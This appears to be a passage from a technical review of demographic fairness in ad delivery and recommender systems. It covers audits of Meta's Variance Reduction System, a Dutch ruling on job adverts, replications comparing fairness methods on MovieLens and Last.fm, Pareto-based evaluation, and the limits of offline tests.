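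Meta does not report the race of the people who see an advert, so the team used North Carolina's voter records, which list voters' race, gender and address. They built audiences of 30,000, balanced by race and gender, so that a viewer's location revealed their race. For instance, an audience can include only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others, which makes it possible to infer viewers' race from Meta's report on location. Six adverts, two attributes and three audiences for each combination gave 36 pairs.

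The VRS worked by its own measure. Without it, the variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Gender needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 adverts were already below 5 per cent without the VRS. The team could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts under the VRS. This assumes that the system hits its target on average, which favours a finding that it works. But the change in who saw the adverts does not depend on that estimate. Black viewers made up between 60 and 65 per cent of the hair product advert's audience without the VRS, and 43 or 44 per cent with it.

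For the same money, the labelled adverts also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. Advertisers cannot see this extra cost, because Meta bids on their behalf and does not report the adjustment.

For the hair product advert, which tends to reach Black women, the balance came mostly from showing the advert less. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw less of it with the VRS on. In a fifth, the advert lost many viewers in one group without gaining as many in the other. Penalties on group gaps can cause the same levelling down in training. The campaigns were small and short, and the two versions ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed between them. Repeating the tests reduces that problem but does not remove it.

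The result for job adverts matters most for recommenders in general. Using the hair product advert, the team compared the three labels that are supposed to switch on the VRS:

| Label | Black viewers |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |

With an employment or credit label, the variance stayed above 10 per cent, much as it did with no label. The test covers one advert on three audiences, but it gives reason to doubt that Meta's voluntary extension to job and credit adverts, where it has no legal targets to meet, works as well as the version the settlement required.

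### How an unequal system could still comply

The agreed measure also allows large inequalities because it counts impressions instead of people. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advert, showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people an advert reaches.

Each advert also counts equally towards the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, which the team used because Meta publishes data on them, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions. Meta could therefore have met the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did.

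Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the system does not cover combinations of race and gender. Suppose half of an advert's impressions go to Black men and half to white women. If the eligible audience is evenly balanced, the variance is zero for both race and gender, even though no Black women or white men saw the advert. Ebadolahi also objects that the system ignores disability and national origin, and that it does not ask people which opportunities they want to see. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off personalisation for housing, job and credit adverts while keeping it for the rest.

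Balance can cost less than it did under the VRS. In a further 36 comparisons, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Ordinary advertisers could not do the same for real housing adverts, because Meta's *Special Ad Categories* bars them from choosing an audience by gender, and they seldom know their audience's race. Meta could divide the budget for them using its own estimates. However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach.

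### After the settlement's term

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has kept using the VRS since then. Austin's statement was still online in July 2026 but was last updated in December 2023. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), published on 29 July 2026, sets out new rules for housing, employment and financial adverts, so those special categories outlasted the settlement, but it does not mention the VRS. The categories' survival does not show that the VRS is still running, because they also trigger Meta's limits on targeting, which are older than the VRS.

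Outsiders could repeat the paired test to check whether Meta has switched the system off or weakened it. If an advert with a housing label now reaches the same mix of people as an identical advert without one, Meta probably has.

### The Dutch ruling on job adverts

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the same kind of skew in job adverts, ruling that Meta discriminated by gender in showing them to Facebook users. The case drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, described in Anadolu Agency's October 2026 interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender.

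In the interview, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, still presented the ruling as establishing the discrimination. But the institute's rulings are not legally binding, so this one alone does not force Meta to change its system.

Meta's targeting limits do not solve this problem. Advertisers who reach Europe have had to label job adverts since December 2021, and they may not choose the gender of the audience for a labelled advert. This rule restricts only the advertiser, so the delivery system can still send an advert for mechanics mainly to men because men have clicked on similar ones. Meta also says that it removes features that state or suggest protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, job and credit adverts in the United States and Canada. Imana and colleagues found race gaps in unlabelled adverts, so their results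 do not show whether removing these features works, but the need for the VRS as well suggests that Meta did not expect it to be enough.

### Getting the labels

Every adjustment in this section needs some demographic information, which companies often lack. They can ask users for it, but people who answer may differ from those who don't. They can also estimate it, as Meta does for race, but errors in the estimates may hide part of the gap between groups. Estimates based on surnames and ZIP codes work only where a census publishes suitable figures, and they are of little help with disability or sexual orientation. Companies can train on the users with the highest losses without demographic labels, but they still need labels to check how this affects a particular group.

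European law is a further obstacle because it forbids companies from processing data on race, health, religion and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Gender and age are personal data but do not have this special protection. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024 and before its amendment in July 2026, created an exception for high-risk systems, which include tools for targeting job adverts and evaluating candidates. Providers of these systems could process the protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, after establishing that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the protected data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

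This exception would fit a European version of LinkedIn's re-ranking by ethnicity better than it fits the VRS. The VRS makes a new estimate for each batch of viewers while an advert runs, so it is unclear when the correction is finished and the company can delete the data for good. A film or music recommender would not normally count as high-risk, so its provider could not use the exception to check whether the service works worse for an ethnic minority.

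## Comparing the methods under one protocol

LinkedIn and Meta could measure their adjustments on live traffic. Anyone choosing between the other methods has to rely on published test results, which are hard to compare. Ganhör and colleagues reported an NDCG@10 of 0.621 for MultVAE on MovieLens 1M, while Yu and colleagues reported 0.044 for the same architecture on the same data. The second score is lower because Yu and colleagues hid fewer films and ranked them against the whole catalogue. The test setup can therefore affect scores much more than the choice of fairness method does.

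Boratto and colleagues tried to remove such differences in their 2022 replication, *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*. They collected 15 methods from recent leading conferences and journals, managed to reproduce eight, and ran the same tests on those eight.

### Eight methods, one set of tests

The team used MovieLens 1M and a small subset of Last.fm-1K containing 155 men and 113 women. They compared women with men and younger users with older ones, dividing the age groups at 35 for MovieLens and 25 for Last.fm to make them as close to equal in size as possible.

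Some of the eight methods produce ranked lists and others predict star ratings. For lists, the team measured the utility gap as the larger group's NDCG minus the smaller group's, so a negative number means the smaller group gets better recommendations. For ratings, they compared the groups' typical errors. They also measured recommendation independence with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the two groups' score distributions. With two data sets, two attributes and two fairness goals, each combination of method and base model could produce eight results.

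The table shows one result from each family.

| Family | Method | Intended effect | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Resampling by gender, with ItemKNN on MovieLens | Utility gap 0.038 → 0.030 | NDCG 0.140 → 0.134 |
| In-processing | Independence penalty by Kamishima's team | Difference in score distributions 0.056 → 0.032 | Gap in rating error 0.029 → 0.046 |
| Post-processing | Re-ranking by Li's team, with neural collaborative filtering on MovieLens | Utility gap 0.018 → 0.015 | NDCG unchanged at 0.120 |

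Resampling lowered accuracy by 4 per cent and the gap by 21 per cent. Re-ranking did not lower accuracy, but it closed only a sixth of the gap. Across the replication, the methods usually lowered accuracy only slightly and often did little to narrow the gap.

The independence penalty achieved more of its intended effect, reducing the difference between the score distributions by 43 per cent, but it also widened the gap in rating error by 59 per cent. Yao and Huang had warned that such a penalty can pull predictions away from people's actual preferences, and it may do so more for one group than the other. For a company that wants equal accuracy, this method would therefore have made the problem worse.

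The replication also shows that the smaller group is not always the one served worse. On Last.fm, the base models served women, the smaller group, better than men. A method that simply gives the minority more influence may therefore favour the group that is already ahead there.

### Who gained from a narrower gap

The published figures do not give each gender's accuracy, but one can work it out. Men make up 71.7 per cent of MovieLens users, so if $g$ is men's average NDCG minus women's,

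$$\overline{NDCG}_{women} = \overline{NDCG} - 0.717\,g, \qquad \overline{NDCG}_{men} = \overline{NDCG} + 0.283\,g.$$

Resampling lowered women's NDCG from 0.113 to 0.112 and men's from 0.151 to 0.142, so the gap narrowed only because recommendations for men got worse. The same happened when Melchiorre and colleagues duplicated women's listening histories. Re-ranking raised women's NDCG by about 0.002 and lowered men's by about 0.001. This is a better result because the gap narrowed partly through better recommendations for women, but users would hardly notice changes this small.

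### Why the replication could not rank the methods

Each method ran on different base models, so the table doesn't fairly compare the three families. ItemKNN started with an NDCG of 0.140 and a gap of 0.038, while neural collaborative filtering started with 0.120 and 0.018. Resampling removed more of the gap partly because the gap was larger to begin with. A fair comparison would combine every method with every base model, which is often impossible because many in-processing methods are built into one model.

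The methods also have different goals. The independence penalty targets independence and resampling targets the utility gap, so judging either by the other's measure would be unfair. Vassøy and Langseth call for more consolidated concepts of fairness, standardised measures and more thorough comparisons between methods. Standard measures would make the results easier to read, but someone would still have to decide which goal matters for a given service.

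Few of the base models were deep, and the replication is now four years old. It predates Adv-MultVAE, LEGO, Cofair, the graph augmentation by Boratto's own team and all the methods for language models. It also did not train an attacker on the embeddings to test the third goal, a neutral representation.

### The 2023 extension

A year later, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Perspectives of Consumer Fairness in Recommendation*, extended the replication. They looked only at ranked lists and judged each method on eight properties:

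- **Applicability:** it can run on many kinds of model.
- **Coherence:** it helps the disadvantaged group without reversing the gap.
- **Consistency:** it works on any data set and for any grouping of users.
- **Data robustness:** it copes with uneven data.
- **Reproducibility:** other researchers can run the original code.
- **Scalability:** it can handle many more users and items.
- **Trade-off management:** it preserves the accuracy of the base model.
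- **Transferability:** it also works on models it was not designed for.

The table shows some of their results for gender, from the summary by Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation*. The figures for women and men follow from the overall NDCG, the gap and the group sizes. "Balanced neighbourhoods", a method by Burke, Sonboli and Ordonez-Gauger, adjusts whose behaviour the model uses for each user.

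| Method, base model and data | NDCG | Women's NDCG | Men's NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, UserKNN, MovieLens | 0.137 → 0.131 | 0.115 → 0.114 | 0.146 → 0.138 |
| Re-ranking, neural collaborative filtering, MovieLens | 0.117 → 0.057 | 0.106 → 0.058 | 0.122 → 0.057 |
| Re-ranking, neural collaborative filtering, Last.fm | 0.250 → 0.138 | 0.292 → 0.153 | 0.219 → 0.127 |
| Balanced neighbourhoods, SLIM-U, Last.fm | 0.320 → 0.301 | 0.355 → 0.259 | 0.295 → 0.331 |

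Re-ranking now roughly halved accuracy for both women and men, whereas in 2022 it left overall accuracy unchanged. The base model was almost the same in both years, so the difference must come from the re-ranking step or its settings. For example, a stricter limit on the gap would force the re-ranker to replace more items. Boratto and colleagues do not explain the change in their summary. A single published figure deserves little weight when one team can get such different results from the same method on the same data.

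The last row shows a failure of coherence. Women had been ahead by 0.060, and after the correction men were ahead by 0.072. Reporting the gap without its sign would show a modest increase and hide the reversal.

Frisch, Léger and Grandvalet designed their method to make predicted scores independent of the sensitive attribute, but the difference between women's and men's score distributions grew on both data sets, from 0.013 to 0.025 on MovieLens and from 0.120 to 0.126 on Last.fm.

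Boratto and colleagues gave resampling and re-ranking the most above-average marks. They judged re-ranking the only method that reduced unfairness consistently across data sets and attributes. However, their definition of consistency does not include accuracy, so a method can count as consistent by making recommendations worse for everybody. Re-ranking lowered overall NDCG with all four of its base models on both data sets. Resampling had the best trade-off, but mainly because it changed little.

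Neither method transferred well to base models from the other papers. Re-ranking and balanced neighbourhoods would also need unmanageable amounts of time or memory on much larger data sets. In the full article, Boratto and colleagues add that some methods reduce demographic unfairness but favour popular items even more, and that a method that works for gender may not work for age. They recommend testing on several attributes and data sets.

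### One method on many models

Unlike the replication, the 2024 benchmark by Boratto's team tested a single method, graph augmentation, on many recent models. The gap fell more often on the larger data sets. On MovieLens and a Last.fm sample, each with about a million interactions, it fell in 29 of 36 combinations of model and attribute. On the three smaller data sets, with between 44,000 and 354,000 interactions, it fell in at most five of 27.

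Besides the mismatch between validation and test data in small data sets, Boratto and colleagues point out that these sets had smaller gaps to begin with, which left less to correct. The search ends when the gap stops shrinking, so there is no danger of stopping too late. But the software then keeps the best step found since it began adding links, even if the gap at that step is larger than at the start.

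The team also tested a common argument for changing the data, that any model can learn from the improved version. They retrained seven other recommenders, including neural collaborative filtering and a diffusion model, on the most successful augmented graph for each data set. On MovieLens and Last.fm, the gender gap grew in 12 of 14 cases. With a matrix factorization model on MovieLens, it rose from 0.0173 to 0.0216, while NDCG fell from 0.122 to 0.116. The added links had apparently corrected the errors of one trained model rather than a fault in the data that affected all the models.

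This benchmark therefore covers modern graph networks but only one fairness method. Shared software could make broader comparisons easier. *FairDiverse* (2025), for example, is a toolkit that lets a researcher choose a base model, a data set and a fairness method by changing a few settings. Its published examples for recommendation cover in-processing and post-processing, but its pre-processing examples are for search.

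Newer papers still adapt their tests to the methods they compare. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) uses separate settings for some of its competitors. One competitor produces lists of different lengths for different users, so the paper compares it with the new method at the competitor's average list length. This is a reasonable way to compare those two methods, but the results cannot be compared with figures for lists of ten.

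### Reading a Pareto frontier

If a method improves fairness but lowers accuracy, we can't tell from those two measures alone whether it is worth using. We can still rule out any recommender that another dominates, meaning that the other is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. The recommenders that remain form the Pareto frontier.

The table applies this to the 2023 extension's MovieLens results for gender, ignoring the sign of the gap. PMF and BiasedMF are forms of matrix factorization.

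| Recommender | NDCG | Utility gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.140 | 0.038 | Yes |
| UserKNN | 0.137 | 0.031 | Yes |
| ItemKNN, resampled | 0.134 | 0.030 | Yes |
| UserKNN, resampled | 0.131 | 0.024 | Yes |
| PMF | 0.119 | 0.013 | Yes |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.117 | 0.016 | No, PMF dominates it |
| BiasedMF | 0.112 | 0.017 | No, PMF dominates it |
| Neural collaborative filtering, re-ranked | 0.057 | 0.001 | Yes |
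| PMF, re-ranked | 0.056 | 0.002 | No, re-ranked neural collaborative filtering dominates it |

The other nine recommenders in the summary are all dominated. PMF is on the frontier without a fairness method, and its gap is less than half that of resampled ItemKNN. The choice of base model can therefore affect the gap more than the correction does, but most papers compare a corrected model only with its uncorrected version and with other corrections.

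The frontier also depends on the choice of axes. If we plot women's accuracy against men's, only ItemKNN and UserKNN, both uncorrected, remain on it. ItemKNN has an NDCG of 0.113 for women and 0.151 for men, and UserKNN has 0.115 and 0.146. Every correction in the table, and PMF, gives both groups lower accuracy than UserKNN, so these methods look useful only to someone who values a small gap in itself. Levelling down can put a recommender on the earlier frontier, but it can't put one on this frontier.

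Small differences on a frontier may be noise. The figures have only three decimals, and a different random split of the data could move some of these recommenders on or off the frontier.

### Distance from the best attainable trade-off

A frontier can still contain many recommenders. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) combine accuracy and fairness into a single score, which is a recommender's distance from the best trade-off the data allows. They consider fairness to items, meaning that each film or song should appear in users' lists about equally often.

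The frontier comes from the test answers, not from trained models. An "oracle" with access to every user's hidden items fills each list with as many of them as possible, which gives the highest attainable accuracy. The software then replaces the most frequently recommended item in one user's list with an item that nobody has been shown or, if there is none, with the least recommended one. It measures accuracy and fairness again, and repeats the step until recommendations are spread as evenly as possible. The results trace the frontier from the most accurate point to the fairest.

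Next, the evaluator chooses a reference point on this frontier. A weight $\alpha$ of 0 selects the most accurate end, 1 selects the fairest, and 0.5 selects the point halfway along the frontier's length. A recommender's score is its straight-line distance from the reference point, so lower is better:

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy}_{ref})^2 + (\text{fairness} - \text{fairness}_{ref})^2}.$$

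Suppose the frontier runs through the (accuracy, fairness) points (0.9, 0.3), (0.8, 0.6), (0.7, 0.7), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.9). The halfway point is (0.7, 0.7).

| Recommender | Accuracy | Fairness | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

None of the three dominates another. A is very fair and ranks first by the plain average, but it rarely recommends anything people want. C ranks first by the distance, as it is the closest to an even balance.

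Rampisela and colleagues applied the method to four recommenders, each used alone and with each of three re-rankers, on six data sets. The most accurate of these 16 combinations was never the fairest. Existing measures that combine accuracy and fairness gave different combinations the top score, and none reliably matched the ranking by distance. Constructing the whole frontier takes a lot of computing, so the team proposed estimating it from a few evenly spaced points.

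Distance from a single point can penalise a recommender for being too good. In the example, a recommender at (0.5, 0.7) has a distance of 0.20, while one at (0.51, 0.8) has a distance of 0.21, even though the second is better on both measures. Anyone who uses the distance should therefore check for dominance first. The formula also treats a difference of 0.1 in accuracy as equal to a difference of 0.1 in fairness, which may not reflect what each is worth to users.

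The method does not carry over directly to utility gaps between women and men. A good list for one person takes nothing from another, so an oracle that knows everybody's hidden items can give every user an NDCG of 1. Accuracy is then perfect and the gap is zero, so the frontier shrinks to a single point. Any trade-off between accuracy and the utility gap comes from the limits of actual models and data, so researchers have to build that frontier from trained recommenders, as in the table above. For recommendation independence, however, even an oracle has to give up accuracy to make women's and men's lists alike where they like different films, and a frontier built from the test answers would show how much.

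### Equal groups, unequal people

A zero gap between women and men is compatible with very poor recommendations for many members of both groups. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, measured inequality between groups and between individuals on the same scale. One of their measures is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. For $n$ users with accuracies $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average $\bar{x}$, it is

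$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same accuracy and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. Suppose two women have NDCG scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and two men have 0.6 and 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, so the Gini index between groups is 0, but between the four individuals it is 0.325.

The team asked four open language models, with seven to nine billion parameters, to recommend films, music and jobs. They divided film viewers into 12 groups by gender, age and whether they worked. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate of the four models on average for films. When its prompt included no demographic details, the Gini index was 0.130 between the 12 groups and 0.705 between individuals. For music, the corresponding figures were 0.162 and 0.462. Inequality within groups was nearly as high as inequality between all individuals, however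 the team defined the groups.

Some of the inequality between individuals comes from the way the test works. GLM-4-9B found at least one relevant film for 37.7 per cent of users, so the other 62.3 per cent had an NDCG of zero. With that many zeros, the Gini index is at least 0.623, even if everyone else has the same score. It would be that high even if the model had the same chance of success with every user, because luck alone would decide who got a hit. Averaging over a group removes most of this random variation. To find out whether the model consistently serves the same people badly, one would have to test each user several times.

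Chance also affects the average scores of small groups. Rampisela and colleagues found that dividing users by more attributes at once increased the measured inequality between groups. Some of that increase may be real, since a system can serve women and older people reasonably well on average but fail older women. But in the job data, half of the 36 groups had seven members or fewer. Individual NDCG scores had a standard deviation of 0.183, so the average for a group of seven has a standard error of about 0.07, which is more than the overall average of 0.041. Differences of that size would appear even between randomly chosen groups of seven.

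Individual measures cannot simply replace group measures, because none of them consistently ranked the eight combinations of model and prompt in the same order as the group measures. A service that wants to know whether it disadvantages women still has to compare women with men, and should also look at the spread within each group. One simple way to do this is to report the percentage of women and of men who get no relevant recommendations.

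The team suggests adding terms to the training loss that penalize inequality within and between groups. These terms would need the same safeguard as any penalty on a gap, because making the best-served users worse off also lowers the Gini index between individuals if it brings them closer to the rest.

### Two genders and two ages

Nearly all the gender results in this field compare women with men because the data sets have only those two labels. Non-binary people either appear under one of them or are lost when researchers remove users without a stated gender. Even with a third label, a data set would need many more people to show how well a recommender serves such a small share of users. If 1 per cent of MovieLens users had chosen that label, the group would have about 60 people. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between individual NDCG scores, the group's average would have a standard error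 of 0.026, which is larger than most of the gender gaps that Boratto's team measured on MovieLens.

Age has the opposite problem, since the data contains more detail than the comparisons use. In the replication, "older" means 35 or over in the MovieLens tests and 25 or over in the Last.fm tests. Suppose NDCG is 0.14 for people under 35, 0.13 for those from 35 to 55 and 0.06 for those over 55, and that people over 55 make up a tenth of the older group. The older group then averages 0.123 and the gap is only 0.017, although people over 55 get recommendations less than half as good as everyone else's. A method could close that gap by slightly improving the lists of people in their forties.

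### The same old data

*Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviews the 51 papers that the ACM's conference on recommender systems accepted for its reproducibility track from 2020 to 2025. The track grew from two papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025, probably in part because it began accepting other kinds of work in 2023, such as new data sets, software and surveys. The replications rely largely on the same few data sets, algorithms and tests as the research they check, so they can show that a result holds on MovieLens without showing that it holds elsewhere. Many also extend the original experiment instead of repeating it exactly, as the 2024 benchmark did when it replaced the small Last.fm data set with a larger one.

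*Aligning Performance with Contribution*, published in October 2026, still uses MovieLens 1M, whose members joined the site in 2000. Hundreds of research teams have tuned models on these data, so some published improvements probably depend on quirks of the data set. As alternatives, Boratto and colleagues mention a very large Last.fm data set that needs too much computing for most studies and an Alibaba shopping data set that lacks user identifiers.

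### Tests on recorded choices

Rampisela notes in her thesis that most research on fairness in recommenders relies on offline experiments, which use recorded choices instead of live users. The details of such a test can make a recommender look much better than it is. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* ranks one hidden item per user against 99 randomly chosen ones. Suppose a model ranks the hidden film 300th in a catalogue of 3,700. About eight of the 99 random films will rank above it, so it comes ninth in the test and counts as a success in a list of ten. On the real site, the user would never have seen it. If the hidden films tend to rank 300th for women and fifth for men, both count as successes, and the test can make a serious gap between the groups look small.

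How researchers divide the data by time also matters. The 2024 benchmark trained on each person's earliest choices and tested on their latest. One person's training data could therefore come from after another person's test period, so the model learned from data that a live system would not yet have. Rampisela and colleagues avoided this in *Stairway to Fairness* by using the same cut-off date for everyone. Their test is more realistic, but together with their other filters, the cut-off left only 620 test users from the 6,040 people in MovieLens and 523 from the 321,000 in a job data set, so there are far fewer people in whom to detect a difference between groups.

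A live experiment would avoid both problems, but it needs far more users than most academic researchers can reach. Suppose women click on 5 per cent of the lists they see, and a fairness method raises this to 5.25 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance, a service would need about 120,000 women with the method and as many without it, if each sees one list. Checking whether the gap between women and men had narrowed by the same amount would take twice as many women, and an equal number of men.
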